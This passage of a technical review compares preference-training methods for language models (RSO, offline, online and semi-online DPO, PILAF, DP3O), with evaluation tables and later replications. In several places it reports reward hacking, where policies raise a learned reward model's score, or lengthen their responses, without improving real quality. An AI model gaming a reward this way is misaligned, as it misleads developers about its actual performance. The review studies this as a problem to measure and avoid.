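Pairing 64 responses at random barely helped. But a tournament among the same 64 came within 0.8 points of RSO, even though it isn't designed to sample from any optimal policy. Its later rounds compare good responses with other good responses, as RSO pairs also tend to do. The simplest explanation is that such comparisons are useful however a developer obtains them. RSO still has a practical advantage because it needs only 4 training pairs per prompt, while the tournament produces 63.

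Holding a tournament among the responses chosen by rejection sampling raised the ranking-model score from 92.37% to 93.35%, but did not improve the PaLM 2-L score. The original hinge loss, combined with RSO pairs, produced the highest ranking-model score of any 770M policy on TL;DR, 93.36%, but a lower PaLM 2-L score than either of the other losses. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the policy had learned to raise its ranking-model score without improving its summaries.

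### What did people prefer?

In the human evaluation, raters saw one response from each of three policies, which differed only in the source of their pairs. They scored each response from 1 to 5 and chose the best. Three people judged each example, and the majority decided which response was best. These are the results for the logistic loss:

| | Human pairs | SFT pairs | RSO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
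| TL;DR, chosen as best | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| TL;DR, average quality | 3.84 | 3.74 | 4.02 |
| Helpfulness, chosen as best | 15% | 22% | 31% |
| Helpfulness, average quality | 3.04 | 3.21 | 3.37 |

The percentages don't add up to 100 because some examples had no clear winner.

People preferred RSO on both tasks, by a wider margin than PaLM 2-L's scores suggest. On TL;DR, PaLM 2-L rated the policy trained on SFT pairs slightly above plain DPO, but people chose its summaries only half as often as DPO's. Vote-splitting might explain part of the gap, since in a three-way choice a policy can lose votes to a slightly better one with similar answers. But it can't explain why people also gave the policy's summaries a lower average quality score. The order was the same for the hinge loss with the reference, where people chose RSO 46% of the time, direct training on the preference data 21% and training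 on SFT pairs 11%.

On this evidence, switching to SFT pairs made summaries worse, and the entire improvement over DPO came from rejection sampling. On helpfulness, the average human rating rose by 0.17 with the switch to SFT pairs and by another 0.16 with rejection sampling, whereas in the PaLM 2-L evaluation nearly all of the gain came from the switch. The human results are therefore the strongest evidence for rejection sampling.

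However, they may rest on few examples. Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not say how many examples people judged. The median of the 47 raters completed 16 tasks, which suggests a small study, though a few raters could have completed many more.

### What the study cannot show

The experiments do not include RLHF. Liu and colleagues explain that they lacked expertise in it and that earlier work had shown DPO to be a competitive alternative. Their results therefore can't show whether RSO narrows any gap between DPO and PPO.

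The experiments also did not measure how close a trained policy came to π*, even though the method was meant to estimate π* more accurately. Win rate against reference answers does not measure this closeness. A policy can raise its win rate by moving further from the SFT model, and the win rate does not account for the resulting increase in KL divergence. An experiment with a known reward function could have measured the distance from π*, at least for short responses.

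The results also depend on the ranking model, which matched human preferences in 73.2% of held-out comparisons for TL;DR and 69.8% for helpfulness. These figures don't necessarily mean the model is poor, because even a perfect model would agree with Bradley–Terry labels only 73.1% of the time when two responses differ by one point of reward. But RSO uses the ranking model to compare responses that are mostly good, and its accuracy on these is probably lower. The gold model was hardly more accurate on helpfulness, at 70.2%, so it provides little independent confirmation there.

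Using the ranking model to choose checkpoints may also have disadvantaged plain DPO, since only the policies with SFT and RSO pairs were trained on that model's labels.

### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since tested RSO with newer models, and have found smaller gains or none.

Xiong and colleagues compared RSO with DPO using a 3-billion-parameter model. They treated the scores of a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used that model to label the original pairs, so they could measure true reward directly. They also used it to pick the best DPO checkpoint, which made DPO a stronger baseline. The starting model had an average reward of 0.27, DPO reached 2.15 and RSO reached 2.25. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, RSO won 36, lost 30 and tied 34, a gap that chance could easily produce. RSO's responses were also about 14% longer, and reward models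 often favour longer responses.

In the same experiment, rejection sampling in several steps, which can get closer to the target policy than a single step, reached a reward of 2.59. Its reward was also higher than ordinary RSO's at the same KL divergence, and its responses were no longer than DPO's. This may support the idea behind RSO, that approximating the target policy more closely is worthwhile. But the multi-step version also trains repeatedly on responses from improved models, which could explain the improvement.

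The closest test of the original claim is in *BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024), which compared the same three sources of pairs. *BRAIn* used TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for the dialogue. For SFT and RSO pairs, it trained on 32 responses to each prompt, arranged in 16 pairs. The judges were the language model Mixtral-8x7B and the reward model that had labelled the pairs.

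| Task and judge | Human pairs | SFT pairs | RSO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, training reward model | 54.60 | 87.37 | 84.59 |
| Dialogue, Mixtral | 67.02 | 66.68 | 67.22 |
| TL;DR, training reward model | 86.72 | 90.86 | 91.24 |
| TL;DR, Mixtral | 60.26 | 60.55 | 60.41 |

The source of the pairs made no detectable difference to Mixtral's scores, as all the gaps are smaller than the 95% margins of about 1.2 or 1.3 points on each figure. On dialogue, switching from human to SFT pairs raised the training reward model's score by 33 points, almost the same as the ranking model's gain in the original study. Under independent judging, the switch produced a gain of 15.6 points in the original study but none here. Pandey and colleagues regard this as a sign of reward hacking.

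The two studies used different models, reward models and judges, so it is uncertain why their results conflict. DPO on human pairs worked much better in the second study, perhaps because a larger policy could learn more from other models' responses. Pandey and colleagues also do not report how many candidates RSO chose its 32 responses from. If the pool was small, rejection sampling would have had little effect.

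Another of their experiments suggests that developers can gain more from changing how they use the reward model's scores than from changing where they get the responses. Starting from SFT pairs on dialogue, they first replaced the all-or-nothing labels with probabilities derived from the rewards, which raised the win rate from 66.8% to 69.3%. Comparing all 32 responses at once, instead of in pairs, raised it to 73.9%. Periodically sampling new responses from the policy during training then added only 0.5 points.

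Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) tested rejection sampling in *RainbowPO* as one of several possible additions to DPO. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for length, using two judges, GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their version of RSO replaced each response's reward with its percentile among the candidates, to put different prompts on the same scale, then paired the best accepted response with the worst. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points.

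| Judge and measure | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, length-controlled | +0.99 | −1.05 |
| GPT-4, raw | +0.21 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3, length-controlled | +1.08 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3, raw | −1.94 | −1.92 |
| Average | +0.09 | −0.93 |

Length normalisation divides each response's log-ratio by its length. The standard errors for plain DPO under GPT-4 were 0.77 points with the length correction and 1.46 without it, so most of these changes could be noise. Zhao and colleagues left rejection sampling out of their final method. Using percentiles changes the target distribution, so this experiment tests a variant of RSO, not the original algorithm.

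More recent comparisons often omit RSO. A table in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) compares ten preference-training methods and an SFT baseline on four models, but not RSO, and *RePO* (2025) measures its improvements against DPO and SimPO. One likely reason is that such studies mainly compare losses, while RSO is mainly a way to produce preference pairs.

The standard DPO baseline has also changed. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct generated five responses to each prompt, and the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed the preference pair. Plain DPO in that study therefore already used the model's own responses and a reward model's labels, the two features that accounted for most of RSO's gain on helpfulness in 2023.

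## Is it better to sample from the model as it trains?

RSO estimates the optimal policy once and draws all its pairs before the policy starts training. Developers can instead draw pairs from the policy as it trains. The current policy generates two or more responses to each prompt, a person or a reward model picks the best one, and the DPO loss updates the policy. The updated policy then generates the next responses.

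Iterative DPO may have only two or three rounds, each covering a large batch of prompts, while in online DPO the policy generates new responses after every update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this range with one number, s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Online DPO has s = 1, ordinary offline DPO has s = ∞, and the paper calls the values in between semi-online.

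### Where the pairs end up

Under the conditions of the derivation, DPO approaches π* whatever the source of the pairs, as long as they link the responses. If the reference policy stays fixed, the current policy therefore approaches π*, and the pairs it generates become more like pairs sampled from π*. In the three-response example, the policy that generates the pairs starts as the reference policy, which produces C 20% of the time, and ends up producing C 53% of the time. Online DPO thus ends up with the pairs that Liu and colleagues wanted, without estimating π* in advance.

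This holds if people label each new pair. If a reward model fitted once labels them instead, the distribution of the pairs approaches the optimal policy for that reward model, which is also RSO's target.

Sampling from the current policy helps more when the policy cannot represent π*. In the earlier example with a best, a middle and a worst response and a one-parameter policy, DPO scored 2.109 on the RLHF objective with equally common pairs and 2.128 with pairs from π*. When DPO drew pairs from its current policy until the policy stopped changing, it scored 2.152, almost the same as the 2.154 of RLHF with the true reward. As the policy's probability of the middle response falls, the misleading comparisons of middle with worst drop from a third of the pairs of different responses to 11%.

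The result is less clear for the example with two equally good responses and a bad one. Exact training that starts at the uniform policy stays there, because the updates from the pairs still cancel. But when the policy generates the pairs, a small tilt towards one good response makes that response appear more often and beat the bad one more often. With a reward of 1, the tilt grows if β is below about 0.31. This is close to the threshold for RLHF, which also leaves the uniform policy when β is below 0.33.

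Sampling from the model as it trains takes more computation and more labels, because online DPO needs at least two new responses and a judgement for every pair. Human judges would have to be available throughout training, so the experiments below use a reward model or an automatic checker instead. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 only to generate responses. Semi-online training is easier to organise because the generating model stays frozen for s updates, so separate machines can generate all the responses for those updates in parallel.

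### How the sampler affects the speed of DPO

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, ask how many updates DPO needs to reach π* with different sources of pairs. They consider a fixed list of responses, a separate parameter for each one, and rewards between 0 and 1. In their main setting, every update uses the exact gradient, as if each pair had unlimited labels. They measure the error on a pair by

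δ(y, y′) = r*(y) − r*(y′) − β log( π_θ(y) π_ref(y′) / ( π_ref(y) π_θ(y′) ) )

This is the true reward gap minus the implicit one, and it is zero on every pair only at π*.

The paper compares three samplers. The uniform sampler draws both responses at random from the list. The other two, DPO-Mix-R and DPO-Mix-P, mix uniform pairs with pairs in which one response comes from a distribution that favours high rewards and the other from one that favours low rewards. DPO-Mix-R defines these distributions with the true rewards, which are unavailable in practice, so DPO-Mix-P uses the policy's own implicit rewards instead. The table gives the guaranteed maximum error on any pair after T updates.

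| Sampler | Bound | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 0.588 | 0.203 | 0.070 |
| DPO-Mix-R | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 0.5 | 0.0078 | 0.0000000005 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 0.611 | 0.032 | 0.0000002 |

The bound shrinks by the same factor at each update with uniform pairs (linear convergence), while the mixed samplers roughly double the number of correct digits each time (quadratic convergence). A lower bound for three responses with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1 shows that convergence with uniform pairs can actually be this slow.

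The speed-up comes from correcting for the shape of the logistic function. DPO's update on a pair depends on the difference between two probabilities, σ(true gap) − σ(implicit gap), but the error that training has to remove is the difference between the gaps themselves. The logistic function flattens out for large gaps, so the same error in reward produces a weaker update there. Its slope at a gap of z is σ′(z), and

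1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z)

Drawing each pair in proportion to this quantity gives equal errors equal weight. The 2 corresponds to the uniform pairs, and the two exponentials correspond to drawing one response in proportion to exp(r) and the other to exp(−r). With the right learning rate, one update then removes the error to first order, leaving only a term proportional to its square.

For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, this rule compares A with C 1.87 times as often as A with B. The best sampler for speed therefore favours pairs with one good and one bad response, unlike a concentrated π*. But with exact gradients, drawing a pair twice as often has the same effect as doubling its weight in the loss, so the theorem applies equally to how comparisons are weighted and how responses are sampled.

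Shi, Zhou and Du prove that when gradients are noisy but the noise is small, the mixed samplers reduce the error to a multiple of the noise level within a few updates. DPO-Mix-P needs an extra step that discards some pairs with large implicit gaps. With limited labels, the uniform sampler was slower in their simulations, but their theory does not establish this because it has no matching lower bound for that sampler.

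#### From uniform pairs to the current policy

Uniform sampling over all possible texts would produce gibberish, so a practical sampler needs a different base distribution. To choose one, Shi, Zhou and Du derive an exact formula for how far a policy falls short of π* on the RLHF objective:

shortfall = E[ δ(y, y′) ] − β · KL( π* ‖ π_θ ), with y drawn from π* and y′ from π_θ

In the three-response example with β = 1, an untrained policy has an average δ of 0.650 and a KL divergence of 0.323, and the difference is the shortfall of 0.327 found earlier. The pairs on which errors matter most therefore have one response from π* and one from the current policy. Shi, Zhou and Du offer this as an alternative explanation for why RSO works. It is a better explanation than the maximum likelihood argument, but it supports taking only one response in each pair from π*.

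Since π* is unavailable, they use the current policy, π_θ, for both roles. For some pairs, their practical sampler draws both responses from π_θ. For the rest, it draws one response from a distribution proportional to π_θ^(3/2) · π_ref^(−1/2), which exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from one proportional to π_θ^(1/2) · π_ref^(1/2), which undoes half of that change.

They tested this sampler over three rounds on two sets of prompts, Safe-RLHF and Iterative-Prompt, using a reward model to label the responses. The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts after the third round, computed with the same reward model, and standard deviations over three random seeds.

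| Source of pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Current policy | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
| One response from each | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

Most of the mixed sampler's gain over ordinary DPO comes from sampling from the current policy, which adds 5.0 points on Safe-RLHF and 4.5 on Iterative-Prompt. The mixture adds another 2.4 and 0.9 points, though the 0.9 is within the variation between seeds. Shi, Zhou and Du emphasise the combined gains of 7.4 and 5.4 points.

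This is one of the cleaner comparisons of sources, since the methods had the same labeller and computing budget. It shows that the current policy can be a better source than the reference policy in a real training run, although both lead to π* in theory. However, the judge and the labeller were the same model, so they could share the same mistakes. Shi, Zhou and Du also acknowledge that they lacked the resources to run public benchmarks.

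### PILAF

In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar sampler from a different goal. They want each DPO update to move the policy in the direction that most increases the RLHF objective J under the true reward.

The gradient of J can be written as an average over pairs from the current policy, in which each pair counts in proportion to the true reward gap minus the implicit one. DPO's gradient has the corresponding difference in probabilities instead. The cure is the same 1/σ′ correction, applied to pairs from the current policy instead of uniform ones. The theoretical version, T-PILAF, defines an optimistic and a pessimistic variant of the policy:

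π⁺(y|x) ∝ π_θ(y|x) · exp( r_θ(x, y) ) and π⁻(y|x) ∝ π_θ(y|x) · exp( −r_θ(x, y) )

where r_θ is the implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref). With a calculated probability, T-PILAF draws one response from π⁺ and the other from π⁻. Otherwise it draws both from π_θ. Feng and colleagues also weight the prompts in the loss, and prove that

∇L_DPO = −c · ∇J + a second-order error

for a positive constant c. This bears on the strictest meaning of equivalence. DPO and RLHF have different losses for suboptimal policies, but with this source of pairs their updates point in nearly the same direction before training reaches the optimum.

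The second-order error is small only if the implicit rewards are close to the true ones, and a limited policy may never get them that close. In the one-parameter example, T-PILAF settles at an objective of 2.146, slightly below the 2.152 from plain sampling from the current policy.

The practical version, PILAF, draws from π⁺ and π⁻ half the time and applies the formulas word by word, combining the raw scores (logits) that the current and reference models give each possible next word. For π⁺, it uses (1 + β) times the current model's logits minus β times the reference model's. For π⁻, it uses (1 − β) times the current model's logits plus β times the reference model's. Because this requires running both models, a pair takes 3 units of generation on average instead of 2.

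All these samplers draw from distributions of the form π_ref · (π_θ/π_ref)^k, where k = 0 gives the reference policy and k = 1 gives the current one. A k above 1 exaggerates the current policy's differences from the reference.

| Method | k for one response | k for the other |
|---|---|---|
| DPO as first proposed | 0 | 0 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 1 |
| Hybrid sampling | 1 | 0 |
| Practical mixed sampler | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 0.5 |
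| PILAF | 1 or 1 + β | 1 or 1 − β |

Both recommended sources are therefore mixtures centred on the current policy, and neither involves estimating π* in advance. Once training reaches π*, the draws with k = 1 come from π*, but the others still come from policies on either side of it.

#### Is PILAF statistically optimal?

Feng and colleagues also analyse how informative each label is. A comparison is informative if the two responses have similar rewards, so people are unsure which is better, and if they would move the model's parameters in very different directions. Data collected with T-PILAF give the most precise estimates of the parameters that most affect J near π*. The shortfall is then at most roughly proportional to d/n for d parameters and n labels, whatever the true rewards are.

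They describe this as optimal, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, which does not rule out a better sampler. In the three-response example with β = 1 and 1,000 labels on pairs of different responses, the expected shortfall is 0.00195 for T-PILAF at the optimum, 0.00191 for pairs from π*, and 0.00187 when every pair is compared equally often. If pairs that repeat the same response also count towards the 1,000, T-PILAF has a smaller shortfall than pairs from π* (0.0027 against 0.0032) because it draws fewer of these repeats.

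Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts with β = 0.1, and used a separate reward model as the true reward. Unusually, they reported the RLHF objective itself.

| Setting and source of pairs | Reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Iterative, PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
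| Online, current policy | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Online, PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

Most of the improvement comes from staying closer to the reference policy. In the online setting, the lower KL penalty accounts for 0.61 of the 0.69 points gained, and a win rate would have reflected almost none of that 0.61.

### Do the chosen responses matter more than the rejected ones?

A developer who collects pairs also has to decide how good each response should be. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* prove nearly the same theorem about a single update. A response becomes more likely if it beats the responses it is paired with in the data more often than the current policy predicts, and less likely if it beats them less often. A response that is missing from the data does not change.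 Kim and colleagues add that the change is larger for responses that appear more often, so frequent good responses strengthen the signal.

This is only approximately true, because probabilities have to sum to 1. Suppose people compare only A and B, and an update multiplies B's weight by e^0.1 and A's by e^(−0.1). After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, C's probability rises from 0.200 to 0.203, although nobody compared C with anything.

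Language models depart further from the theorem. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on a single pair, the winner became more likely and the loser less likely, as expected, but a response similar in meaning to the winner also became more likely. When they trained on a whole dataset, many of the winners became less likely. They attribute this drop partly to such similarities, because an update meant for one response also changes the probabilities of others.

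#### The argument for the chosen response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. In its formula for DPO's solution, the policy is proportional to π_ref · (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the solution is π_w, so DPO learns to imitate the chosen responses and cannot improve on them.

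The paper also points out that two distributions of rejected responses can lead to similar policies if they differ only where chosen responses are rare. But the formula treats the chosen and rejected distributions symmetrically, so it does not establish that chosen responses matter more in general.

The formula also assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, which isn't true of ordinary preference labels. In the three-response example with every pair equally common, the formula would multiply the odds of C against A by about 17, while the correct factor, from the Bradley–Terry rewards, is e², or about 7.4. The formula does suit datasets like Olmo 3's.

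The paper's analysis of online DPO covers a similar special case, in which the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy. It shows that training then essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. This is easiest to see at the start, when every pair has the same weight in the gradient. Pushing down random samples from a policy has no effect on average, because the pushes cancel out, so only the push towards the chosen responses remains. Ordinary online DPO is different because the policy generates both responses and the labels determine which one is pushed down.

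#### Experiments on response quality

The experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* support its main claim. Raising the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved the results, even when the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed the same. Changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. This does not mean developers can do without rejected responses, as RAFT's weak results in the RSO experiments showed.

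Kim and colleagues found smaller effects. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the model's own samples, as scored by a reward model. The resulting policy beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, with samples from the improved policy, beat the first in 52.1% and ordinary DPO in 58.6%. The 58.6% also reflects extra training, since the second round started from the first round's policy.

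They also study a simple model in which the response is a number, the reward falls with the square of its error, and the policy is a bell curve. If each round uses the previous policy as the reference, the error in the policy's average answer after t rounds is

β / ( β + 2tσ₀² )

times the original error, where σ₀² is the initial variance. With β = σ₀² = 1, a third of the error remains after one round and 1/21 after ten. Kim and colleagues present this as support for online DPO, but the result holds for any source that covers all responses. The improvement comes from moving the reference policy, as in the earlier example of repeated rounds.

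The same model gives a more useful result about best-of-K sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of K candidates and pairs it with another random sample. If the policy's average answer is two standard deviations from the right one and K is large enough for some candidates to be nearly right, each pair provides about 2.5 times as much information as an ordinary pair. If the average answer is already close to the right one, each pair provides at most about three quarters as much. Best-of-K sampling therefore helps most early in training, when the policy is poor.

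### Offline DPO, online DPO and reinforcement learning

The debate about online training goes back to several papers from 2024. Xu and co-authors found that a mismatch between the training data and the model's own responses hurts DPO more than PPO. Tang and co-authors tested explanations for the advantage of online methods, including the data, the optimisation, the loss and the size of the model. Tajwar and co-authors examined when it helps to sample from the current policy and to lower the probability of bad responses, and they recommend "suboptimal, on-policy data" in their title.

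Lanchantin and colleagues compared training across the whole range from offline to online, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained some models on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answer, and others on ordinary user requests, where a reward model scored the response. For DPO, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one in mathematics, and the highest-scoring response with the lowest on user requests. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm based on PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

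The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length and judged by GPT-4) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o). The mathematics and instruction-following scores come from separate training runs.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
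| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points on Math500 and by far more on AlpacaEval 2. The differences between online DPO and GRPO were smaller, and each method did better in some comparisons. This suggests that reinforcement learning isn't the main advantage of RLHF. In mathematics, refreshing the model that generates the responses once every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, so the responses don't have to come from the latest policy.

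Online training also had side effects. The reward model tended to score long answers higher, and responses grew longer during training. After online DPO training on user requests alone, the model's Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. In the mathematics runs, the model's next-word choices became much less varied, and attempts to prevent this did not work reliably. Lanchantin and colleagues also report that DPO training was often unstable.

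*Apertus 1.5* (2026), on an open model, reports sweeps of offline and online DPO and tests of ways to combine them. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares offline DPO with GRPO on a task that requires answers in a strict format. GRPO kept to the format in every test even without a KL penalty, while DPO often broke it at low β. The paper's explanation is essentially the coverage problem described earlier. But GRPO's reward also explicitly penalized breaking the format, so the two algorithms learned from different information.

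### What produces the gains?

Online DPO and GRPO give similar results, which suggests that the loss matters less than the data. But online training changes the data in more than one way.

Sampling from the model as it trains also produces more pairs. For user requests, Lanchantin and colleagues trained for 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts, going through all of them every 32 updates. Offline DPO therefore used the same pairs up to 47 times, while online DPO got new ones on every pass. Some of online DPO's large gain on AlpacaEval 2 may come from this variety rather than from sampling the current policy. The mathematics runs drew on more than 250,000 problems, so repetition is a less likely explanation there, and the gain was smaller. In some runs, the reference policy also changed along with the generating model, which weakens the KL penalty.

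New labels can also contribute information. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues label every new pair with the simulated true reward, which stands in for human labellers. If a reward model fitted to the original dataset labels the pairs instead, new responses can't add information about people's preferences, so any gain must come from making better use of the old labels.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this second case in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They treated a reward model as the source of true preferences and used it to label Anthropic's dialogue data. Offline DPO trained directly on these labels. For iterative DPO, they trained a separate preference model, initialized from the same SFT model, on the same labels and used it to judge new responses over three rounds.

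Their own method, DP3O, generates no new responses but trains the policy on the original pairs to match both the labels and the probabilities that the separate preference model assigns. The table gives the results for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each win rate is the average of the win rates against the starting model's responses and against the preferred responses in the dataset. For the last two columns of win rates, the experimenters reversed 30% or 45% of the preferences at random.

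| Method | Training hours | Clean labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.92 | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 1.55 | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO without any new responses. The separate preference model therefore explains a large part of iterative DPO's advantage, as Zhang and colleagues argue. Iterative DPO still led DP3O by 4.7 points, so new responses may also help, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable.

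The preference model probably helps because it is harder to overfit. When Zhang and colleagues randomly reversed labels, DPO's implicit reward could fit them completely, while a separate model with the same backbone could not. The separate model was also better at picking the best and worst of several new responses. These results are consistent with Swamy and colleagues' argument that a reward can be easier to learn than a policy, and with Pandey and colleagues' finding that replacing all-or-nothing labels with probabilities helped more than periodically sampling new responses.

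It is better to stay offline when the preference labels are very noisy. With 45% of the preferences reversed, the preference model often ranked responses wrongly, and each round of iterative DPO trained the policy on more of these errors. After three rounds, the policy beat the starting model's responses only 17% of the time, compared with 52% for offline DPO.
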